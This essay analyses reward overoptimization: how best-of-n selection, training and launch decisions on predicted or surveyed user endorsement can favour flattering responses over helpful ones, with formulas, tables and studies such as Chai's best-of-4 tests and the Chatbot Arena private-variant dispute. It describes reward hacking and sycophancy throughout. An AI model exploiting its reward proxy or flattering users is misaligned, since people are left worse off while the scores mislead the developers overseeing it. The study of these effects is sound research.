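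A version of an example in their paper shows how much independence matters. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean, and scores all others exactly right. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from an ordinary response with a large positive error as from a response whose quality is really that high. However high a developer sets the threshold, the true quality of the responses that pass it averages no more than one standard deviation above the mean.

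The average true score can also fall as the proxy threshold rises. Responses with proxy scores above 1 include many good ones and have an average true score of about 0.74, while those above 4 are nearly all ordinary responses whose proxy scores are inflated by error, and their average is about 0.3. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) constructs a starker case from 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy agreed perfectly with the true score except among the responses it scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Under best-of-n, the true score rose and then dropped as n grew.

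The same could happen with endorsement if users judge ordinary help well but give their very highest ratings to assistants that flatter them or do all of their work. Endorsement would still track benefit well in a check on ordinary conversations, because nearly all of them fall outside the range where it fails.

Khalaf and colleagues also proved that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true score has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows for a true score that never falls. Because the score cannot recover after a peak, a developer that could measure true benefit would need to find only one peak.

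### Do the curves hold up in later work?

The basic pattern has held up well in later work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used openly available models, a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and found that the gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard best-of-n as n increases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports something similar for robots that choose the highest-scoring of several candidate actions. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen action is more often one that the score overrates.

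The same problem occurs with direct methods such as DPO, which many developers now use to train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods. Instead of using a gold reward model, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. This win rate also rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems to be a more solid result than the formula.

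In that study, with looser limits on KL divergence, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so overoptimization can set in before a developer has used each survey answer once. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model, trained with one of the other methods, showed little or no decline. The larger model was more robust here, whereas the size of the language model made hardly any difference in the 2022 experiment. Size may help in direct methods because one model serves as both the reward model and the assistant.

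Updating the proxy with new comparisons as the language model changes also helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still found a small amount of overoptimization after four rounds.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much data a proxy needs, using the largest gold model so far, with 70 billion parameters. The gold model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that each proxy could support grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. The paper also shows, in a simplified theoretical model, that the possible gain is limited by the KL divergence or the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. A developer with more data can therefore optimize further, but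 not by much.

Survey answers that arrive a month late will always be scarcer than clicks, but this result suggests that the scarcity matters less than one might fear. If the largest gain were proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, a developer with 100,000 comparisons would reach about 91% of the gain available with a million. The best stopping point would also come at about 17% less KL divergence. These figures are rough because the fitted curves include a constant term and the theory also depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

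The evidence for the square-root form is weaker than the evidence for slow growth in general. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, the square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell which is correct. The advantage of the square-root form was clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues optimized against their proxies using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and a method that reweights the same responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They did not train any language model against the proxies.

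The hump therefore appears across several model families and optimization methods. But the language models that researchers trained in these experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading assistants have, and in each case the gold score came from another model.

### What the gold score leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their experiment, which is that it covers the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people really want. People sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked. The researchers cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

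The sponge riddle is a small example of this. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked one that described a pothole as a weakness in a surface that lets water in. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment's curves count the pothole answer as an improvement.

Researchers have since used stronger judges as the reference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a trained model's responses with a panel of three leading models, and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree. On medical and scientific questions, the panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Graders can check a medical answer against a list of requirements, but they have no comparable way to check whether a stranger is better off for having relied on an assistant last month.

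For endorsement, this missing part is probably the larger one. The gold score in these experiments corresponds to the answers users would give to the survey, not to how much they benefited. A larger reward model and more survey answers make it easier to predict what users will say, but they don't correct for cases where users are glad of something that harmed them. A more accurate reward model will learn to reward those cases more reliably.

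The curves are therefore a best case for training on endorsement. They show that even if every user judged their own interests perfectly, training on a prediction of their judgment would eventually reduce the benefit to them. If users systematically misjudge their interests, true benefit may peak earlier than the survey answers do, or never rise at all. A developer could survey new users during training to find when real endorsement starts to fall, but the survey can't show whether true benefit had already started to fall.

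## Is choosing the best of n responses closer to monitoring or to training?

Under the claim, best-of-n selection falls on the safe side because it doesn't change the model's weights. But unlike a dashboard, it can't use users' actual answers. Suppose an assistant writes 16 responses to someone who wants advice on a difficult conversation with their sister. The user reads one, has the conversation, and can say a month later whether they are glad they relied on that advice. They can't say this about the other 15, which they never saw. If they saw all 16, they could say which one they liked best, but they could still experience the consequences of following only one.

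The developer therefore has to rely on a reward model's predictions, and errors in those predictions affect which response is selected. The reward model learns only from responses that users received, so its training data contain few examples of the unusual responses that appear when an assistant writes hundreds of candidates per request.

### How much pressure does a given n apply?

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original model's responses as

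KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by giving every response the model might write a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a response with u = 0.9 has a higher predicted score than 90% of the model's responses. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n ranks below t only if all n do, which happens with probability tⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average log of this density over the selected responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

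| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Average score gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.99% | 4.3 |

The win rate is how often the reward model scores the selected response above a single new response from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is at most n/(n + 1), because the new response has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best when compared with the n candidates. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

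The first limit on selection pressure is the compute needed to generate responses. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats and doubles the number of responses the assistant has to write. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per request.

The second limit is what the original model already produces. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, selection can at most make it always give the same answer, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. In general, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε), where ε is the probability that the original model gives the top-scoring response. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value is already much too high at n = 20. The formula is nearly exact for long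 answers, where any particular wording is rare.

Their results also imply that selection can make any given response at most n times as likely. A response that the model gives once in a million requests will turn up at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. To match the heavy-tailed case in the last section, in which a policy gave one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time, best-of-n would need an n of at least ten million.

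### Selection as a small dose of training

Within these limits, selection favors much the same responses as training would. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, for long responses and an n that grows exponentially with their length, best-of-n becomes equivalent to the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues get close to that ideal by setting n for each request to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If predicted scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their method reaches a given average score with a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the theoretical minimum. Actual training runs need much more divergence for the same gain, but a user who receives the selected responses is in effect talking to a lightly trained model.

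This is why researchers can use best-of-n as a preview of training that takes little compute. *Who's in Charge?* used it to test whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) encourages an assistant to take over people's judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited this, for instance by having the user ask what to do, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to elicit it. They sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 classified every response as disempowering or not. The researchers then selected responses with a standard preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and with two artificial ones, one that always favored disempowering responses and one that always avoided them.

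Selecting responses with the standard preference model did not reduce the share of disempowering ones, but it did not raise it much either. Users' ratings might have led one to expect a larger increase, since conversations with disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. The test was limited, because the classifier sometimes judged nearly identical responses differently, the prompts were artificial, and choosing among 32 candidates applies only 2.5 nats of optimization pressure. A preference model trained on endorsement given a month later might also behave differently.

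### When more candidates make the response worse

Khalaf and colleagues use "inference-time reward hacking" to mean overoptimization by selection, and "hacking threshold" to mean the point where the true score starts to fall. They compare this reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Choosing the best of n responses can do severe damage at a fairly small KL divergence. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a small open reward model picked one. The problems had known solutions. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By the formula, n = 512 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 5.2 nats.

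A simple example shows how few bad responses this takes. Suppose that the top-ranked 5% of an assistant's responses are flattery that does the user no good, and that the benefit of every other response equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random response has an average benefit of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, the highest average for any n. Best-of-16 lowers it to 0.39, worse than no selection at all, because there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 candidates is flattery, which outranks every other response. If only 1% of responses are flattery, the best n is about 10, and best-of-64 is barely better than a single response.

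Real reward models don't rank all the worst responses highest, so this is close to a worst case. Still, it shows that the best n depends on how often the assistant writes responses that the predictor badly overrates.

### How a developer could choose n

Khalaf and colleagues derived a condition for the best n. If r(u) is the average true score of responses with rank u, the true score peaks where

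∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The term in brackets is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n). A slightly larger n therefore gives more weight to responses above that rank and less to those below it. For n = 16, the responses that gain weight are the top 6%. Raising n further helps only if they are sufficiently better than the ones they replace.

The method needs a sample of responses with both predicted and true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but more expensive model. For endorsement, a developer could instead give some users unselected responses, record the predicted scores, and survey these users a month later.

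The number of answers then limits how large an n the developer can check. Out of 2,000 answers, about 120 would concern the top 6% of responses, enough to estimate the share of glad users among them with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The relevant range would contain about 30 answers for n = 64, giving a standard error of about 8 points, and only two answers for n = 1,000.

Scarce data also limit what selection can achieve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, they give no information about any other response. If only a share p of all responses is relevant to a given request, the selector can at best choose among about 2pM responses. They conclude that the KL divergence should grow with log(pM), so n should grow roughly in proportion to pM. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1/10,000, n would be about 26.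 Nobody knows p in practice, and real reward models do generalize from one response to another, so the result is better evidence for keeping n small when data are scarce than for any particular value of n.

Developers can also select less aggressively, for example with soft best-of-n. This method picks each candidate with a probability that rises with its score, so the highest-scoring one isn't always chosen. In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues where the reward model was wrong about only its top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

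Another option is to penalize unusual responses. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts these errors from the score. With this penalty, accuracy on the math problems was 81.1% at n = 512, up from 71.5%. On the hard reasoning tasks, accuracy was 22.1% with the penalty alone and 11.0% with the penalty and the reward model's score combined, so including the score lowered accuracy. An endorsement model with this penalty might also reject unusually good advice.

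The simplest option may be a pass mark, where the assistant writes responses one at a time and shows the first whose predicted score is high enough. In the example with 5% flattery, showing the first response that ranks in the top half takes two attempts on average and gives an average benefit of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for the same KL divergence, but that win rate is based on the reward model's own scores. A pass mark treats all responses above it alike, which is an advantage if the highest scores are the least trustworthy.

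### Best-of-4 in a chatbot app

The clearest live test comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company added best-of-4 to a chatbot with 6 billion parameters. Chai trained the reward models on what users did next, using data from 50 million partial conversations, and then compared versions in A/B tests.

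In one test, new users spent 30 days with a chatbot that used one of three reward models or none. The table shows the change relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back, so a developer that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the wrong one. The mistake became clear after 30 days, when the developer could see how many users had returned. A later survey could reveal a similar mistake in choosing a model by user endorsement. But neither longer conversations nor more returning users would show that users benefited.

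Irvine and colleagues also tried larger values of n. Compared with n = 4, conversations were 6.9% longer with n = 8 and 13.6% longer with n = 16, with no sign of a peak. The company stayed with n = 4 because doubling n doubles the computing cost and slower replies put users off. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Cost and speed will often keep n small in a live product, whether or not the developer is worried about reward hacking.

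In another test, reward models that predicted whether a response would get at least two or at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively. The model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The researchers concluded that avoiding poor responses mattered more than seeking top-rated ones. This is consistent with using predicted endorsement to filter out responses that users are likely to regret.

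### How the limit disappears

Generating 16 responses to show one wastes computation, so developers have an incentive to train the assistant to give the selected response on the first try. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs and that several later methods train a model to imitate best-of-n. If the imitation is perfect, one round of this training adds no more pressure than the selection itself.

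Selection compounds over repeated rounds. The best of 16 responses, each of which is already the best of 16, is the best of 256. If the reward model stays the same and the assistant imitates the chosen responses perfectly, then after k rounds it behaves as if it were choosing the best of 16ᵏ responses from the original model.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
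| 1 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 26.7 |

The developer still generates only 16 candidates per training prompt in each round, so compute no longer limits the pressure. The original model's behavior doesn't limit it either, because eight rounds can make a one-in-a-billion response common. Imperfect imitation can also produce responses the original model would never have given.

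Irvine and colleagues planned a similar cycle. They described best-of-n as a first step toward reinforcement learning and hoped to build a "fly-wheel" that would use new conversations to fine-tune the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Updating the reward model in each round should help, but if each update requires a one-month endorsement survey, ten rounds would take most of a year, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to keep using the old reward model. A developer can also accidentally start the cycle by training a later model on logged conversations, because under best-of-n the logs contain only the winning responses.

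### Where best-of-n belongs

Best-of-n works like training, because software uses predicted endorsement to choose the response to every request and favors the responses that ideal training would favor. With n between about 4 and 16 and no fine-tuning on the results, this effect is weak enough that the risks are reasonably close to those of monitoring, if the predictor is decent. Values around 64 are defensible if the developer has enough survey answers to check the top-ranked responses. With hundreds of candidates or more, or with repeated fine-tuning on the winners, the developer should expect the problems of training.

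Small n also keeps the survey useful. A developer can randomly assign users to n = 1, 4 or 16 and compare their survey answers a month later. If the predicted score rises with n but the share of glad users doesn't, the problem is the predictor, and the developer can turn off the selection the same day. The comparison would miss harmful responses that users are glad of, but best-of-4 can make any such response at most four times as common.

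## How much optimization do dashboards and launch decisions apply?

A launch decision is also a best-of-n choice, but among whole models instead of single responses. If a developer gives 20 candidate models to random groups of users and ships the one with the highest endorsement after a month, n is 20.

The formula from the last section, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 2.05 nats for this choice, slightly more than best-of-16 applies to a response. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2.05 nats measure how far the developer's choice departs from drawing a candidate at random, and the candidates may write almost identically or very differently. Picking one of 20 finished models also passes at most 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information from the survey into the product, whereas a training run uses separate scores for many thousands of responses to change the weights.

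### Twenty candidates

In a simple model, the candidates differ in two independent ways. Quality, Q, is how much a candidate helps people. Flattery, F, is how good it makes them feel about themselves and their choices, whether or not it helps them. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The survey measures Q + F, because users like both, but the true benefit is Q − cF, where c is the harm from a unit of flattery relative to the benefit from a unit of quality.

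The sum Q + F has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate scores about 2.64 on average. Quality and flattery have equal variance and equal weight in the survey, so each contributes half of that, or 1.32. The winner's true benefit is therefore 1.32(1 − c) on average.

| Candidates | Pressure (nats) | Survey reading of the winner | Quality and flattery, each | True benefit if c = 0.5 | True benefit if c = 1.5 |
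|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

At c = 0.5, users gain a quarter of what the survey reading suggests. At c = 1 they gain nothing, and above 1 the developer would do better to pick a candidate at random.

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 20 takes 50 times as much work and raises the expected maximum only from 1.87 to 3.24 standard deviations. Adding candidates also can't turn a helpful survey into a harmful one. The covariance between the survey reading and true benefit is 1 − c, so c determines whether the result is a gain or a loss, and adding candidates only makes it larger. This holds for normal distributions and a constant c, but can fail with the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

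Developers will rarely base a launch decision on endorsement alone. If a developer adds a second score that varies as much as the survey score but is unrelated to it, and ships the candidate with the highest total, that candidate's quality and flattery each fall from 1.32 to 0.93.

### How gains and flattery add up

Developers usually build the next model from the one they shipped last. If they choose each launch from 20 new candidates that vary around the previous winner as widely as the first 20 varied around their average, the gains add up. After five such launches, as many as GPT-4o had in about a year, the shipped model would have gained about 6.6 units each of quality and flattery.

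Five rounds of 20 candidates allow 3.2 million possible paths, but a single choice among 3.2 million candidates would bring only about 3.6 units of each. Successive launches move the model further because each round starts from the last winner and adds fresh variation. Without that variation, the team would soon run out of better candidates.

A constant c is probably too simple over several launches, because a slightly warmer assistant may do no harm, while a very flattering one could change what people believe about their own abilities. Instead, let true benefit be Q − 0.1F², so that harm grows with the square of the flattery. The results below use the average levels of Q and F after each launch.

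| Launches | Survey reading | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 21.1 | −0.6 |

The survey score rises by the same amount with every launch. The fourth launch adds almost nothing to true benefit, the fifth lowers it, and by the eighth users are worse off than they were at the start. True benefit rises and then falls, as it does in the gold-score experiments, although nobody in this example has trained a model on the survey.

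Real launches should drift toward flattery more slowly, because the share of glad users can't exceed 100%, successive candidates may vary less, and staff may notice the flattery. But a developer that compares each candidate only with the current release, and only on the survey, would see a similar improvement at the first launch and the fifth.

### Sampling error and flaws in the measure

The example leaves out chance. Only some users answer the survey, and the candidate with the highest reading will often be one that happened to draw cheerful respondents. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who rank options by uncertain estimates and take the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each is estimated with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average.

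The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are nearly alike, as launch candidates often are. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some wrong simulation figures but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true endorsement rate of 75% and 2,000 survey answers, so that chance moves each measured rate by about one percentage point. The highest measured rate will be about 76.8%, or about 80.7% with 200 answers each. If the developer then surveys new users of the winning model, its measured rate should drop back to around 75%.

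Smith and Winkler's remedy is the Bayesian discounting of noisy scores described earlier. If candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points and the survey's standard error is 1 point, about 81% of the variance in measured scores comes from true differences. A winner that scores 4.2 points above average should therefore be counted as only about 3.4 points above.

Neither new users nor the Bayesian correction will remove flattery. Flattery is a property of the model, so new users will respond to it as the first ones did. If sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to the example of 20 candidates, the winner scores 2.80, of which 1.245 comes from quality, 1.245 from flattery and 0.31 from luck. A second survey removes the luck and gives 2.49. The developer may take this small drop as a sign that it has found and removed the bias, but half of the remaining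 score is still flattery.

### What test-set reuse shows

Machine learning researchers have long worried about a similar kind of selection. They test thousands of models on the same few labeled datasets, publish the best, and base the next models on those. If this selected mainly for luck, part of the published progress would disappear on new examples.

Recht et al. (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding two of the most heavily used image recognition test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new photos from the original sources, reused the original labeling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10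 and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

Later models lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. They should have lost more if their lead came from years of tuning on the old test. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to slightly harder photos rather than to selection on the old test. They could nearly recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new photos.

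In a second, much broader test, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) analyzed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions. Contestants see their score on one part of a test set, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions. Scores on the two parts agreed closely, and even among the top submissions the likely effect of overfitting was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

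Three of the 34 accuracy competitions stood out. In one, the split between the two parts wasn't random. Another had a public test set of 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Similarly, if 4,000 endorsement answers came from the staff of seven companies, the developer would have something closer to seven independent opinions than 4,000.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the result came as a deep surprise. The evidence from automated search is slightly less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined software that tries many training settings and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Overtuning occurs when more searching leads the software to a setting that does worse on new data. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and the other 40% showed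 at least some.

These results are reassuring about sampling error, and an endorsement survey should do even better because each candidate is rated by new users. But the experiments can't reveal a flaw in the measure. The Kaggle study compared two random parts of one test set, so any systematic mistake in the labels would be in both. Recht and colleagues deliberately followed the original labeling process. If the original labelers had tended to call wolves huskies, the new ones might well have done the same, and a model that had learned the mistake would have kept its high rank.

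This hardly matters for photos, since a person can see whether a picture shows a dog, but a survey answer about being glad is a much less reliable guide to benefit. The Kaggle results would apply here if the developer only wanted to know whether the winning model would also win with other users. In the example of 20 candidates, it would also win with other users at both c = 0.5 and c = 1.5.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

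Public AI leaderboards show both problems. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, people enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. The votes measure immediate preference rather than endorsement, but developers have used them to select models, much as they could with survey results.

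Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons. They found that Arena let some companies privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference version, one provider tested 27 variants before releasing a single model that took second place. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

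In a direct test, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. It then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, and their 17-point gap is unremarkable, because with margins of about 20 points, two copies of the same model will differ by about 12 points on average by chance. But a company that can submit many copies can exploit this variation. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects at least some real difference in how people voted.

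The two sides disagree far more about the overall advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for 20 variants in another, which is inconsistent. Arena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily.

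Part of this dispute is about what to count. The variants in the simulations really differ in how often people prefer them, so the best one keeps some of its lead however many people vote. Arena's 11-point figure includes only the gain from luck. Arena considers the rest legitimate, because a company that finds the version people like best has found a better model. LMArena's operators called this "a positive thing" in a statement reported by the news site The Decoder.

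That defense is convincing only if votes track quality, and other data from the same site are evidence against that. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of responses and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it adjusted the rankings for tone, emojis and formatting, models with an emotional style fell, including the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The analysis is observational, and cheerful answers may also be better ones. Still, the effect of tone looks a lot like the flattery term in the example of 20 candidates, and collecting more votes won't remove it.

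An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard and dropped to fifth with an adjustment for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The standard version ranked 32nd. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to optimize for human preference. Meta both customized the model and tested many variants, so the case doesn't show how much of the lead came from selection alone.

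LMArena has counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with a little over 400 public models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, developers may still test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after its release. The new votes should correct for a lucky score, but the winning variant will keep any lead it owes to its tone.

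### What strengthens the pressure

Choosing among finished models applies only weak optimization, mainly because the developer picks from a fixed set of candidates. The optimization becomes much stronger if the developer uses earlier results to design each new round of candidates.

Suppose the candidates differ in 200 small details, such as how a response opens or how often the assistant praises a question, and each detail has two settings. A hundred of the details each raise or lower quality by 0.1, and the other hundred do the same to flattery. Candidates with random settings then have the same spread of quality and flattery as before, and the best of 20 again gains about 1.32 of each. But a developer can also compare candidates to work out which setting of each detail raises the survey reading. This would take about 200 well-chosen candidates if the readings were exact. A model with all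 the better-scoring settings would gain 10 units of quality and 10 of flattery. Testing random candidates would take about 2²⁰⁰ tries on average to find that model.

At this point the developer is doing roughly what a training algorithm does, estimating which small changes raise the score and then making all of them. MacDermott's case for selection assumes that nobody has built the candidates to pass the test, but this developer has. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on test sets, finds much more reason for concern when an experimenter sees earlier test results before designing the next model than when the experimenter designs all the models before seeing any results.

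Private testing can also supply training data. When Cohere went from one variant to three on Chatbot Arena, the share of the site's prompts that it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. The model beat a comparison model on 23.5% of a set of Arena prompts when the mixture had no Arena data, and on 49.9% when it was 70% Arena data. Its score on a general knowledge test didn't improve (66.5% with no Arena data and 65.9% with 70%). Arena objects that the comparison on Arena prompts used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the live site.

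Optimization pressure also rises when a company pays or promotes people for improving a metric. In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity behind it. This is now known as Campbell's law, and it differs from Goodhart's law by focusing on people's reasons to undermine the relationship between an indicator and what it measures.

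The team's easiest way to raise the number may be to survey only the users who finished their task. If 80% of users finish and 85% of them are glad, while only 35% of the rest are, the overall share is 75%, but the team will report 85%. That adds 10 points, while choosing the best of 20 candidates that truly differ by about 2 points brings a real gain of only 3.4. Even an honest team with a bonus at stake will also tend to propose candidates that resemble past winners, drop ideas that might make users uncomfortable, and argue harder for another look at a bad result than at a good one. The 20 candidates then no longer vary at random, because the team has already favored flattery when deciding what to build.

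AI agents that write code could propose variants of an assistant, launch tests, read the results and propose the next variants with little human work. More candidates alone would add little, because going from a thousand to a million would raise the expected maximum only from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The number of survey answers sets a tighter limit. The table assumes that a developer can collect 40,000 answers a month and that the true share of glad users has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across candidates.

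| Candidates | Answers for each | Winner's lead over the average in the survey | Lead that would remain in a large new survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 400 | 7.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | about 20 points | under 2 points |

With the same total number of user answers, testing 1,000 candidates finds a worse model than testing 20, but makes it look far better. Agents would therefore gain little by producing variants faster than users can judge them. They could gain much more by learning from each month's results, as in the example of the 200 details.

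Developers could also avoid waiting for survey responses by scoring variants with a reward model that predicts endorsement. An AI agent could then run thousands of rounds of testing before any user had answered a survey. The developer would be optimizing against the reward model's errors, with the same risks as in training, even though no gradient step would involve the survey. A developer that says it uses endorsement "only for launch decisions" should therefore say how many variants it tried and whether a person or an AI used earlier scores to design them.

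### When a dashboard applies no pressure

A dashboard applies no optimization pressure if different numbers on it would not have changed any decision. The developer then shipped its models for other reasons, so selection on the survey has not inflated their endorsement scores through luck or extra flattery. The scores can show whether a model chosen for its speed or coding test results also left more people glad a month later. They still measure Q + F, and training on related signals such as thumbs-up clicks may have distorted them.

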